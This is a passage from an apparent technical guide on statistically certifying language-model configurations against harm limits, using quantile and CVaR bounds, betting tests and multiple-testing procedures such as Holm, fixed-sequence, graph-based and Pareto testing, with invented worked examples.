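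*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for the case where software updates both t and the model's settings after every reply, and the data may shift. For one fixed configuration, the team needs only the inequality. It picks t using the 2,000 exploration prompts, then uses the calibration prompts to bound the mean excess E[(L − t)₊]. If the team instead picked the t that gives the lowest bound on the calibration data, that would be another form of selection, and the bound would lose its guarantee.

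A poor choice of t loosens the bound but never invalidates it. Raising t by 0.01 above the quantile raises the right-hand side by at most 0.01, but lowering t by 0.01 below the quantile can raise it by as much as 0.19, which is β/(1 − β) = 19 times the change in t. A team that is unsure of the quantile is therefore better off choosing t too high than too low.

The main difficulty is the division by 1 − β, which at β = 0.95 multiplies both the mean excess and any error in estimating it by 20. When all scores are zero and t = 0, Hoeffding's inequality leaves an uncertainty of 0.027 in the mean, which becomes 0.55 in CVaR, exactly the DKW figure. The formula helps only when the team combines it with a bound that is tighter when the mean excess is small.

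To meet the limit α, the team must show that the mean excess is at most m = (1 − β)(α − t). For α = 0.10 and t = 0.02, m is 0.004.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value for such means. Divide the excesses by 1 − t so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let μ̂ be their average and m′ = m/(1 − t) the rescaled target. If μ̂ is below m′, the p-value is the smaller of

- exp(−n h(μ̂, m′)), where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))
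- e × P( Binomial(n, m′) ≤ ⌈n μ̂⌉ ), where e is 2.718…

Both expressions are much smaller than Hoeffding's simple p-value when the target is close to zero. But they depend on the excesses only through their average, so they have to be valid even in the worst case, where each rescaled excess is either 0 or 1.

A betting test uses the individual values. Farzaneh and Simeone describe it as a game that starts with a stake of 1. After each reply with excess Y, the stake is multiplied by

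1 + λ(m − Y)

where λ is the size of the bet, set before seeing that reply and small enough that the factor cannot be negative. If the configuration breaks the CVaR limit, its mean excess is above m, so each factor averages less than 1 and the stake tends to shrink. The final stake is an e-value, and the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A final stake of 20 or more therefore certifies the configuration at the 5 percent level.

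### A worked comparison

Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 replies score 0.02 or less, the highest of them 0.02. Another 80 score 0.04, and the last 20 score 0.14. The measured CVaR is the average of the worst 100 replies, (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.14) / 100 = 0.06. The exploration data gave t = 0.02. The excesses over t are 0.02 for 80 replies, 0.12 for 20 and zero for the rest, so the mean over all 2,000 is 0.002. The formula gives the same CVaR, 0.02 + 20 × 0.002 = 0.06.

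| Method | 95 percent upper bound on CVaR | Passes a limit of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| DKW band | 0.585 | No |
| Band on the top 70 scores | 0.141 | No |
| Rockafellar-Uryasev with Hoeffding | 0.596 | No |
| Rockafellar-Uryasev with Hoeffding-Bentkus | 0.130 | No |
| Rockafellar-Uryasev with betting, λ = 1 | 0.092 | Yes |
| L-statistic (large-sample approximation) | 0.069 | Yes |

In the betting test, 1,900 replies each multiply the stake by 1.004, 80 by 0.984 and 20 by 0.884, which gives a final stake of 46. Hoeffding-Bentkus gives a p-value of 0.28 on the same data, because it treats 20 replies that exceed t by 0.12 the same as two or three that exceed it by nearly 1. The betting test has an advantage whenever the tail is made up of moderate scores. When all the scores are zero, both methods give a bound of 0.03.

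These scores are invented, and other data would change the gaps. The truncated Berk-Jones band with its exact critical value would give a value somewhat below 0.141. Zollo and colleagues use open-source software for that computation.

### A tighter bound that needs a large sample

The last row of the table comes from *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. An L-statistic is a weighted sum of sorted observations, and the measured CVaR is one. In large samples its error is approximately normal, which gives the upper bound

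ĈVaR + z × σ̂ / √n

Here z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. σ̂ is the standard deviation of the scores divided by 1 − β, computed after replacing every score below the measured β-quantile with that quantile. In the example, σ̂ is 0.25, the standard error is 0.0056 and the bound is 0.069. A team should use this CVaR version of σ̂ because the paper's formula for general risk measures, as printed, does not contain the scores.

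The bound is tight because it adapts to one measure and to the spread observed in the tail, but it has no finite-sample guarantee. The paper's introduction refers to finite-sample guarantees, but its theorem shows only that coverage approaches 1 − δ as n grows. The theorem also assumes that scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. A filter that replaces many replies with the same refusal violates this assumption, as do the tied scores in the example.

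At n = 2,000, the approximation can make the L-statistic test pass a configuration more often than its nominal level allows. Suppose every reply scores either 0 or 1, and exactly 0.5 percent score 1. The CVaR at β = 0.95 is then 0.005/0.05 = 0.10, which equals the limit. At the 5 percent level, the test passes this configuration whenever five or fewer replies in the sample score 1, which happens in nearly 7 percent of samples. If the limit is 0.05 and 0.25 percent of replies score 1, the test passes the configuration in 12 percent of samples. The error is relatively larger at the stricter levels that a team needs when it tests many configurations. At a level of 0.05/200, or 0.025 percent, the test passes the first configuration in about 1 percent of samples, 40 times too often. Spreading the two scores slightly, to make the distribution continuous as the theorem requires, would not fix this.

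Shi and colleagues tested the method with 200 calibration points at β = 0.80. The risk stayed under its limit in about 84 percent of trials on each of three tasks, against a target of 90 percent, while truncated Berk-Jones achieved 100 percent. The true shortfall is smaller, because they measured risk on test sets of 500 points, which add noise. By a normal approximation, a bound with exactly 90 percent coverage would appear to hold in about 86 percent of these trials. The shortfall is therefore a weaker reason for caution than the two-score calculation.

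Shi and colleagues propose a replacement that stayed above 90 percent in their experiments and was much tighter than the bands. However, its proof appears to treat the way test scores fall between the calibration scores as independent of the calibration scores, when it actually depends on them. Until someone fixes the proof, a team that wants a proven guarantee should not rely on this method.

### From a bound to a p-value

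Procedures for testing many configurations usually take p-values as input, while most of the methods above produce upper bounds. Farzaneh and Simeone show how to convert an upper bound into a p-value. Let U(u) be an upper bound on the tail measure R that fails with probability at most u. The p-value is the smallest u for which U(u) is at most the limit α.

To see why this works, suppose the configuration breaks the limit, so R is above α. A p-value of u or less then means that U(u) is at most α and therefore below R. This is a failure of the bound, which happens with probability at most u. The argument requires the bound to decrease as u increases, so the team should choose settings such as t or the order statistics once and keep them for every u.

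For the L-statistic, the p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (α − ĈVaR)/(σ̂/√n). In the worked example, the estimate is 7.2 standard errors below α, which gives a p-value below one in a trillion. A sample of 2,000 prompts cannot justify a p-value that small without strong assumptions about the tail. For the betting test, one divided by the final stake is a valid p-value, here 1/46, or 0.022.

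If the team needs only a verdict at one level, it can skip the conversion, compute the bound at that level and compare it with α.

Unlike the sharper tests, a band lets the team choose α and β for a configuration after seeing the results. The statement "F lies above this curve" covers every score and every quantile at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds computed from the curve hold together. The team can read off the quantile at 0.95, then at 0.99, then the CVaR at either level. Snell and colleagues suggest using a band this way when an outside auditor may change what the company has to report. A truncated band gives the same freedom only for the part of the distribution it covers.

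The binomial test at α = 0.10 and β = 0.95 covers only that pair of values. Its sorted-score form lets the team choose α afterwards, but only for a β fixed in advance. If the team tests β = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, each at the 5 percent level, and reports whichever result looks best, its error rate can approach 15 percent.

Methods that leave the choice of quantile open allow fewer replies above the limit. For the 0.95 quantile with 2,000 prompts, the single test allows 83, the band on the top 70 scores allows 69, and the DKW band allows 45. A team that knows which quantile it cares about should fix it and use the single test.

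### Choosing between a quantile and CVaR

A limit on a quantile does not depend on how bad the replies above that quantile are, as the two ten-score configurations showed. CVaR accounts for their severity, but not for how the harm is distributed within the tail.

CVaR also requires more of the harm score than a quantile test does. A quantile test uses only whether a reply is above or below α, so rescaling the scores and α together doesn't change the result if the order stays the same. CVaR treats a score of 0.8 as twice as harmful as 0.4, which few harm scores justify. *Conformal Tail Risk Control* notes that machine scores often have no interpretable scale, and that a toxicity score of 0.85 might be unacceptable in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research. Scoring errors also affect CVaR more. With 2,000 prompts, if the judge wrongly gives one clean reply a score of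 1, the measured CVaR at β = 0.95 rises by about 0.01, a tenth of the limit. In the quantile test, the same mistake uses up one of the 83 allowed exceedances.

CVaR also needs more data when the harm is concentrated in a few severe replies. If all scores are 0 or 1, a CVaR limit of 0.10 at β = 0.95 means that at most 0.5 percent of replies may be harmful. At that rate, a sample of 2,000 replies would contain ten harmful ones on average, but a configuration passes an exact binomial test only with four or fewer. To pass in two-thirds of samples, its true rate must be under 40 percent of the limit, while the quantile test gives the same chance at 80 percent of its limit. Reaching that chance at 80 percent of the CVaR limit would take about 20,000 prompts. When the tail consists of moderate scores, as in the worked example, the betting test can certify CVaR with far fewer prompts.

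The choice of risk measure also affects which configuration is selected. On an emotion-recognition task using Reddit comments, Snell and colleagues chose a threshold by its guaranteed quantile and got guarantees of 0.230 on the quantile and 0.627 on CVaR. Choosing by guaranteed CVaR lowered the CVaR guarantee to 0.570 but raised the quantile guarantee to 0.314. A team that cares about severity can therefore end up with a weaker CVaR guarantee if it selects on a quantile and reports CVaR afterwards.

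A quantile limit suits a deployer who can name a score above which a reply is unacceptable, sees little difference between degrees of unacceptable, or has only a few thousand prompts. CVaR is better when replies above the limit range from rude to dangerous and the score measures that difference reliably. A deployer who worries about severity but distrusts the scale can set two quantile limits, for example at most 5 percent of replies above 0.10 and at most 0.5 percent above 0.50. The configuration must then pass both binomial tests, with at most 83 replies above 0.10 and at most 4 above 0.50. Each test can run at the full 5 percent level, because a configuration that breaks either limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that limit.

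## Testing a fixed list of configurations with one overall error rate

Suppose the team writes down all 200 configurations before it sees any calibration data. It then needs no prompts for exploration and can test every configuration on all 4,000 prompts. Each configuration gets an exact binomial p-value from its count of replies above 0.10. The team must decide how small a p-value has to be for certification, so that the probability of certifying any unsafe configuration is at most δ = 0.05. The procedures below differ in how they divide δ among the tests.

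### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate δ equally among the 200 configurations and certifies each one whose p-value is at most δ/200, or 0.00025. The earlier bound on the overall error rate, m times the level of each test, is then at most 200 × δ/200 = δ, however the results are correlated. With 4,000 prompts, a configuration passes if at most 153 of its replies score above 0.10.

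Only the unsafe configurations count towards that ceiling, as the proof in Farzaneh and Simeone makes explicit. If 20 of the 200 are unsafe, Bonferroni's error rate is at most 20/200 × 5 percent, or 0.5 percent, so the team has used at most a tenth of the error it was willing to accept. Holm's procedure recovers some of the rest:

1. Sort the 200 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with δ/200, the next with δ/199, the next with δ/198, and so on.
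3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its level, and certify every configuration before it.

Holm's procedure keeps the error rate at or below δ. Suppose m₀ configurations are unsafe. Just before the procedure first certifies one of them, all m₀ are still among the remaining configurations, so the current level is at most δ/m₀. A false certificate therefore requires at least one unsafe configuration to have a p-value of δ/m₀ or less, which happens with probability at most m₀ × δ/m₀ = δ.

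Holm certifies everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, with the largest gain when most configurations on the list are safe. If 150 configurations pass with 153 or fewer replies above 0.10, the level for the next one is 0.05/50 = 0.001, which allows up to 158 such replies. If only ten pass, the next level is 0.05/190 and the limit is still 153.

Holm's correction is also common in ordinary safety evaluations. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used it for 21 tests of whether a method for speeding up language models made them comply with more harmful requests. Those tests looked for evidence of harm, but certification requires evidence of safety, so a non-significant result did not certify the model as safe.

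Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, give a general proof for procedures that work in steps. It has two requirements:

- If the procedure has certified all the safe configurations and nothing else, the chance that its next step certifies an unsafe one is at most δ.
- Enlarging the certified set never makes the test stricter for the configurations outside it.

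A team that invents its own stepwise rule should check that the latter requirement holds for any certified set and any larger set containing it, even if the two could never occur in the same run. Goeman and Solari give a counterexample in which the levels never tighten during any run but the error rate still exceeds its limit.

### Fixed-sequence testing

Bonferroni treats all 200 configurations alike. Often the team knows beforehand that some are more likely to be safe, and fixed-sequence testing uses that knowledge:

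1. Put the configurations in order before looking at the calibration data, with those most likely to be safe first.
2. Test the first configuration at the full level δ.
3. If it passes, certify it and test the next one, again at level δ.
4. Stop at the first failure, and certify nothing after it.

The procedure tests each configuration at the full level δ, however long the list is. Let λ* be the first unsafe configuration in the order. Every configuration before λ* is safe, so certifying them is not an error. The procedure can reach a later unsafe configuration only by certifying λ* first. A false certificate therefore requires λ* to pass its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

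The team doesn't know which configuration is λ*, but the order and the true harm levels determine it before the calibration data arrive. If the team sorted the configurations by their results on the calibration data, λ* would depend on those results and the argument would fail. An order learned from separate data is valid.

Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the family-wise error rate equals the probability that λ* passes. If λ* is barely over the limit, the procedure's error rate is close to δ, whereas Bonferroni's is usually much lower.

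Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, even if later configurations would pass. If the third configuration in the order has 178 replies above 0.10, one more than the test allows at level 0.05, the team certifies only the first two, even if each of the remaining 197 has fewer than 100 such replies. A poor order never invalidates the guarantee, but it can make the certified set very small.

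The multi-start version limits this problem. The team chooses k starting points in advance and, from each one, tests configurations in order at level δ/k until one fails. Testing from a given starting point can certify an unsafe configuration only if the first unsafe configuration at or after that point passes, which has probability at most δ/k. Adding these probabilities over the k starting points bounds the chance of any false certificate by δ.

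Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which a model labels photographs, using 4,000 calibration images and 1,001 thresholds. Under one limit, which allowed half of the labels to be false on average, the median image received six labels with either version of fixed-sequence testing and five with Bonferroni, so Bonferroni was only modestly more conservative, even with a thousand tests.

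### Ten filter thresholds as one chain

For a given system prompt and temperature, the team can order the ten filter thresholds from strict to lax. All ten act on the same stored replies, so a stricter filter replaces every reply that a laxer one replaces, and possibly more. If the replacement is a refusal with a harm score of zero, making the filter stricter can never raise the harm of any reply.

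Unlike filter thresholds, system prompts and temperatures have no reliable order, so the team makes a separate chain of thresholds for each of the 5 × 4 = 20 combinations of prompt and temperature. In each chain, it runs a fixed sequence of tests, starting at the strictest threshold. Each test uses level δ/20 = 0.0025, which allows up to 161 replies above 0.10.

Within a chain, the count of replies above 0.10 cannot fall as the filter gets laxer. If a threshold has a count of 161 or less, so do all the stricter ones, and testing cannot stop before reaching it. The procedure therefore reduces to finding the laxest threshold in each chain with a count of at most 161, then certifying it and all the stricter ones. The team has to correct for testing only 20 chains instead of 200 configurations. The cutoff would still be 161 with 100 thresholds per chain, or 2,000 configurations in all.

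This shortcut requires the team to run the same stored replies through every threshold. If the team generated new replies for each threshold, chance could put the counts out of order and end a chain early, as the guardrail study's out-of-order filter results illustrate. The shortcut also fails if the harm classifier sometimes scores a refusal above 0.10 because of the prompt's content. The guarantee still holds in both cases, because its proof requires only that the team fix the order in advance.

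The table gives the exact binomial marks for 4,000 prompts. The last column shows how low the true share of replies above 0.10 must be for a configuration to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

| What the team tests | Level of each test | Most replies above 0.10 | As a share | True share with an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration, or one chain, named in advance | 0.05 | 177 | 4.43% | 4.2% |
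| 20 chains | 0.0025 | 161 | 4.03% | 3.8% |
| 200 configurations, Bonferroni | 0.00025 | 153 | 3.83% | 3.6% |

The first row applies to a single configuration and to a whole chain, so a team that commits to one system prompt and one temperature can test all ten thresholds at the full 5 percent level. Considering the other 19 combinations lowers the allowed share by 0.4 percentage points, and ignoring the chain structure lowers it by another 0.2.

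The team does not have to split δ equally. If it expects one combination of system prompt and temperature to be the best, it could give that combination's chain half the budget, 0.025, and divide the other half among the remaining 19 chains. The favoured chain's mark would then rise from 161 to 172, and each of the others' would fall from 161 to 159. The team must choose the split before seeing the calibration data.

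### Passing unused budget along a graph

If every threshold in a chain passes, even the least strict, the chain has no tests left and its error allowance of δ/20 is still available. Graph-based testing lets the team transfer that allowance to other chains. Two groups of statisticians introduced the method independently in 2009, according to *Adjusted inference for multiple testing procedure in group sequential designs* (2023).

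Each configuration i starts with a budget δᵢ, and the budgets add up to δ. For each pair, the team also sets gᵢⱼ, the fraction of i's budget that j receives if i passes. The fractions leaving any configuration add up to at most 1. Then:

1. Find any configuration whose p-value is at most its current budget, and certify it. If there is none, stop.
2. Pass its budget on, so that each remaining configuration j now has δⱼ + δᵢgᵢⱼ.
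3. Remove i from the graph and reconnect the arrows that ran through it. For remaining configurations k and j, the new fraction is (gₖⱼ + gₖᵢgᵢⱼ) / (1 − gₖᵢgᵢₖ).
4. Return to step 1.

If several configurations qualify at once, the team can certify them in any order without changing the final decisions, according to *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020).

The proof resembles Holm's. The budgets never add up to more than δ, and removing one configuration never reduces another's budget. Until the procedure first certifies an unsafe configuration, it removes only safe ones. At that point, each unsafe configuration's budget is at most what it would be if the procedure had removed every safe one, and those budgets also add up to at most δ. The probability that the procedure certifies any unsafe configuration is therefore at most δ.

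For the filter chains, the team gives δ/20 to each chain's strictest threshold and nothing to the others. When a threshold passes, its whole budget moves to the next one in its chain. When the laxest threshold passes, its budget is split equally among the starts of the other 19 chains. If a chain's start has already passed, its share follows the reconnected arrows to the next untested threshold. After one chain passes completely, each of the others has δ/20 + δ/(20 × 19) = δ/19. After ten chains pass, the remaining ten have δ/10 each and their mark rises from 161 to 164. This is Holm's procedure with chains in place of single configurations.

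*graphMTP* (2026), which describes software for such tests, notes that Holm's procedure and fixed-sequence testing are special cases of the graph method. The fallback procedure, which spreads the starting budget along a chain so that one failure doesn't end the testing, is another. All of them are shortcuts for closed testing, in which the team tests, for every group of configurations, the claim that all its members are unsafe. The team certifies a configuration only after rejecting that claim for every group that contains it. With 200 configurations there are 2²⁰⁰ − 1 groups, or about 10⁶⁰, while the graph method needs at most 200 steps.

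Angelopoulos and colleagues used graph-based testing to choose among about a million pairs of thresholds for an image classifier, with 8,000 calibration images and an allowed error rate of δ = 0.1. The chosen pair broke a limit in 10 percent of 1,000 random splits, so the procedure appears to have used all of its allowed error rate despite the number of candidates. They checked each split for violations on only 2,000 test images, which adds noise, so the exact match with δ is partly luck.

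### What more tests cost in prompts

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple formula for the cost of testing more configurations. If a configuration's measured share is g below the limit, its p-value from that inequality is exp(−2ng²). For this to be at most δ/m, the number of prompts must satisfy

n ≥ ln(m/δ) / (2g²)

For a given margin g, the number of prompts therefore grows with the logarithm of m/δ. The table below compares this growth with what the binomial test requires. Its last column gives the approximate number of prompts needed for an 80 percent chance of certifying a configuration whose true share is 4 percent.

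| Tests sharing δ = 0.05 | ln(m/δ), relative to one test | Prompts needed, binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2,800 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5,200 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 5,900 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 8,300 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 12,200 |

The number of prompts the binomial test requires grows slightly faster than the formula predicts. The first few alternatives each add more prompts than later ones do. Going from one test to ten nearly doubles the number of prompts, while going from 200 to 10,000 increases it by less than half.

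The margin g matters more than the number of tests. Because g is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. Certifying a configuration with a true share of 4.5 percent instead of 4 percent adds more prompts than increasing the list from one configuration to 200. A team can often save more data by dropping configurations that are certain to be close to the limit than by simply shortening the list.

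### Choosing the most helpful member of the set

The guarantee covers the whole certified set, so the team can rank its members by helpfulness on the same 4,000 prompts. This doesn't break the rule against selecting and testing on the same data, and the ranking needs no correction of its own, because it cannot add an unsafe configuration to the set.

The chat example in Zollo and colleagues follows this pattern. The organisation first finds which of its 25 prompt combinations meet the toxicity limit, then uses the same validation data to choose the one with the highest average helpfulness score. If it used Bonferroni, it would test each combination at level 0.05/25, or 0.2 percent.

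In the running example, a laxer filter refuses less, so the most helpful certified configuration in each chain is usually the one with the laxest filter, unless the helpfulness score also penalises harmful replies. That usually leaves at most 20 candidates to search.

With 4,000 prompts, picking the candidate with the highest measured helpfulness inflates that measurement only slightly. If helpfulness scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of each average is 0.0047. If the 20 candidates were equally helpful and their results independent, the highest measured average would exceed the true average by about 0.009.

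The team can choose freely only among configurations in the set. If the most helpful configuration has 165 replies above 0.10 and the mark is 161, it has no certificate, and its helpfulness can't make up for the difference.

### Why the false discovery rate is not enough

Statisticians who test many hypotheses often control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead of the family-wise error rate. Here the FDR is the expected share of certified configurations that are unsafe, counted as zero when none are certified. Farzaneh and Simeone present controlling the FDR as an option when the list is long and a few false certificates are tolerable.

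The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The team sorts the 200 p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × δ/200, and certifies the k configurations with the smallest p-values. Every clearly safe configuration raises k, which makes the test easier for the doubtful ones to pass.

In the earlier case, 180 configurations are clearly safe and 20 are barely unsafe, and the unsafe ones are the most helpful. The 180 safe ones pass easily, so k is at least 180 and the level is at least 0.045. At that level, a configuration can pass with up to 176 replies above 0.10, one fewer than with no correction. Each unsafe configuration then has about a 4 percent chance of passing. On average 0.8 of them pass, in a certified set of about 181, so the FDR is about 0.5 percent, a tenth of the permitted 5 percent.

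However, the team deploys the most helpful configuration in the set, which is unsafe whenever any unsafe configuration passes. If the 20 results are independent, the team deploys an unsafe configuration in 58 percent of samples, compared with 64 percent with no correction. Holm's procedure would keep this to 4 percent.

A stricter variant, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, controls the FDR under any correlation by dividing δ by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200, which is about 5.9. With this procedure, the team in the same example still deploys an unsafe configuration in 12 percent of samples, more than twice the 5 percent it accepts.

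The FDR is an average over the certified set, but the team doesn't choose from that set at random. FDR control is reasonable for making a shortlist to retest on new prompts. It could also suit a company that deploys all the certified configurations, gives each an equal share of traffic, and can tolerate a few that exceed the limit. To choose one configuration by helpfulness, the team needs to control the family-wise error rate.

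### Using the correlation between configurations

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst possible dependence between tests, but the 200 configurations answer the same prompts, so its real error rate is lower than the nominal rate. The Šidák correction, which is exact for independent tests, would not help, because it raises the per-test level only from 0.00025 to 0.000256 and leaves the threshold at 153.

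Resampling methods estimate the actual dependence from the data. Goeman and Solari describe the stepwise approach that Romano and Wolf published in 2005. A version for the team's problem would work like this:

1. For each configuration, compute how many standard errors its measured share lies below the 5 percent limit.
2. Draw 4,000 prompts at random from the calibration set, with replacement, keeping all 200 scores for each prompt together.
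3. Shift each configuration's results so that its average in the original data sits exactly at the limit, and recompute the distances from step 1. Record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off.
5. Certify the configurations whose original distance exceeds the cut-off. Remove them and repeat with the rest until no more pass.

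Keeping each prompt's scores together preserves the correlation, and taking the largest distance accounts for the number of configurations. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, a normal approximation gives a level of about 0.0007, which corresponds to a mark of 156 replies instead of Bonferroni's 153. At a correlation of 0.9, the mark would be about 166. Using the 20 chains gives a mark of 161 without estimating correlation. Resampling across the chains would raise that mark by only two or three replies if their correlation is near 0.5.

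The team gives up the finite-sample guarantee in exchange for this gain. Goeman and Solari explain that estimating the cut-off by resampling controls the error rate only approximately, though the approximation improves as the sample grows. Exact versions exist when some rearrangement of the data leaves its distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis. For example, if the null hypothesis is that two groups are identical, one can shuffle the group labels. The claim that more than 5 percent of replies score above 0.10 does not provide such a rearrangement.

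The approximation is probably tolerable for the quantile limit, since a configuration near the limit has about 200 replies above 0.10 in the sample. It is much less trustworthy for CVaR when harm is concentrated in a few severe replies. Resampling only redraws replies already in the data, so if the sample has too few severe ones, most of the redrawn samples will too. In that case, a team should use an exact test with Holm or the chains.

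## Searching first and testing second: Pareto testing

Fixed-sequence testing tests every configuration at the full 5 percent level, but it needs a good order, and the team has a natural order only for its filter thresholds. Pareto testing learns an order from one part of the data and tests on the rest. This leaves the team with fewer prompts for testing but a shorter, better-ordered list of configurations to test. The trade is clearly good with thousands of configurations, but it is close with the team's 200.

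### The procedure

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues set out the method in 2022 for limits on average losses. Applied to the team's problem, it runs as follows:

1. Split the 4,000 prompts at random into an exploration half and a test half. All replies to a prompt stay on the same side.
2. On the exploration half, estimate the harm and helpfulness of every configuration.
3. Keep only the configurations on the Pareto frontier of these estimates.
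4. Compute a p-value for each remaining configuration, still on the exploration half, and sort them from the smallest p-value (apparently safest) to the largest.
5. Go through the list in that order on the test half. Compute a new p-value for each configuration, certify it if the p-value is at most δ, and stop at the first failure.
6. Deploy the most helpful certified configuration.

With a single harm limit, the list also runs from least to most helpful, because a riskier configuration stays on the frontier only if it is more helpful than the safer ones. The last configuration to pass is therefore usually the one to deploy.

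Step 3 matters because testing stops at the first failure. A configuration that another one beats on both counts is unlikely to be the final choice, but if it fails its test, the configurations after it can't be tested. *Learn then Test* had earlier proposed split fixed-sequence testing, which also uses held-out data to choose the order of tests but doesn't discard configurations for being less helpful.

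### Why the search does not spoil the guarantee

The exploration half determines the list and its order. The test prompts are independent of both, so each p-value from the test half is valid for its configuration, and the earlier proof of fixed-sequence testing applies. This is true whatever the exploration half contains, so the overall chance of a false certificate is at most δ. The exploration p-values serve only to sort the list. They carry the selection bias described earlier, so the team can't use them as evidence of safety.

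During exploration, the team can do anything as often as it likes, including reading the worst replies, rewriting a system prompt, trying another temperature, switching to a better harm classifier or choosing the threshold t for a CVaR test. None of this counts as an extra test if the team settles everything before it looks at the test half. If it revises a prompt because of the test results, it needs new test prompts.

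Exploration data also don't have to come from the deployment distribution. A team could use last quarter's traffic, a public prompt collection or prompts written by another model, because a misleading test order can make the chosen configuration less helpful but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. A team with such data can keep all 4,000 calibration prompts for testing.

### Several harm limits at once

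A team may have more than one limit, such as the earlier pair of at most 5 percent of replies above 0.10 and at most 0.5 percent above 0.50. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues compute a p-value for each limit and use the largest as the configuration's p-value. A configuration then passes only if it passes on every limit, so, as before, the test needs no correction for the number of limits.

The same rule puts different limits on a common scale for sorting configurations. Suppose one configuration has 60 exploration replies above 0.10 and 7 above 0.50, while another has 78 and 3. The first is far inside the limit at 0.10, but its p-value for the limit at 0.50 is 0.22. The second has p-values of about 0.01 for both limits, so it goes first.

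Extra limits put more configurations on the frontier, because a configuration can stay on it by being best on one kind of harm alone. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues suggest an optional pruning step that compares configurations only on their largest p-value and on the quantities to be optimised. With this step, a configuration can't stay on the frontier just by being unusually good on a limit it would have met anyway.

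Limits can also be set for single topics, but a configuration must then be far below the limit to be likely to pass. A topic that makes up 5 percent of traffic supplies about 100 of the 2,000 test prompts. If at most 5 percent of replies on that topic may exceed 0.10, a configuration passes only if at most one reply in the sample does. To pass in four samples out of five, its true share of such replies on the topic would have to be about 0.8 percent.

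### Using tail tests

The published method uses p-values for means. Its proof needs only a valid p-value on the test half, so it still holds when p-values from the tail tests are used instead. For the quantile limit, the team counts the replies that score above 0.10. With 2,000 test prompts, a configuration passes if at most 83 replies, or 4.15 percent, are above that score.

The team should measure harm by that same count when it draws the frontier, not by the estimated quantile, because the two can rank configurations differently. One configuration might have a 0.95 quantile of 0.05 but 4.5 percent of replies above 0.10, because its few bad replies score far above the rest. Another might have a 0.95 quantile of 0.09 but only 3 percent of replies above 0.10. The first looks safer by quantile, but the second is much easier to certify.

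For CVaR, the best way to order the configurations is by their p-values from the test the team will use later. The betting test can certify a configuration with many moderate scores when Hoeffding-Bentkus can't, so sorting by Hoeffding-Bentkus p-values may put the wrong configuration first. The large-sample L-statistic is acceptable for sorting, although it is too unreliable to certify anything on 2,000 prompts.

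Noise in the tail estimates distorts both the frontier and the order of testing. At a true share of 4 percent, the exploration count averages 80 with a standard deviation of about 9. Suppose 20 equally helpful configurations all have that true share. The lowest of their counts will average about 64 if their results are independent, and about 68 if the correlation is 0.5. In the independent case, the lucky configuration joins the frontier with an estimated risk of about 3.2 percent, and the other 19 drop out. Its expected count on the test half is still 80, and it fails about one time in three. A good configuration with an unlucky count can also drop off the frontier, so the team never tests it.

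Sorting by estimated CVaR is less reliable when the harm comes from a few severe replies. For example, two configurations whose replies score either 0 or 1 might have true CVaRs at β = 0.95 of 0.02 and 0.06. In samples of 2,000 replies, they would average two and six harmful ones. If the results are independent, the worse configuration looks at least as safe as the better one in about 10 percent of samples. Since any order is valid, the team could sort by a less noisy measure, such as the share of replies above a moderate score, if it expects that share to rise and fall with CVaR.

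### Six configurations and two test samples

Suppose exploration leaves six configurations on the frontier. The numbers in the table below are invented. The table includes the true shares to explain what happens, but a real team would not know them. Samples A and B are two possible draws of the test half.

| Place in order | True share above 0.10 | Helpfulness (exploration) | Count above 0.10 (exploration) | Count in test sample A | Count in test sample B |
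|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.58 | 36 | 37 | 33 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.63 | 47 | 45 | 52 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 0.67 | 60 | 74 | 86 |
| 4 | 3.4% | 0.71 | 67 | 66 | 70 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 0.74 | 75 | 79 | 77 |
| 6 | 5.2% | 0.78 | 98 | 107 | 101 |

In sample A, the first five configurations have 83 or fewer replies above 0.10 and pass. Configuration 6 fails, which is correct because it breaks the limit. The team deploys configuration 5, which has a helpfulness of 0.74.

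In sample B, configuration 3 has 86 such replies and the testing stops there. The team can deploy only configuration 2, at 0.63. Configurations 4 and 5 are safe and would have passed, but the procedure never reaches them.

Configuration 3 doesn't belong on the frontier, because configuration 4 is both safer and more helpful. Configuration 3 stayed there only because its exploration count was 60 when 76 was expected. It fails in about 19 percent of test samples. If the results are independent, the team gets as far as certifying configuration 5 in about 68 percent of samples. Without configuration 3 in the list, it would do so in 84 percent.

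Bonferroni on all 4,000 prompts would have reversed the result in both samples. It allows 153 replies above 0.10, or 3.83 percent. Configuration 5 has 75 + 79 = 154 across both halves of sample A, which is one too many, but passes in sample B with 152. The team would have certified it in both samples by using the 20 filter chains, which allow 161.

### What splitting the data costs

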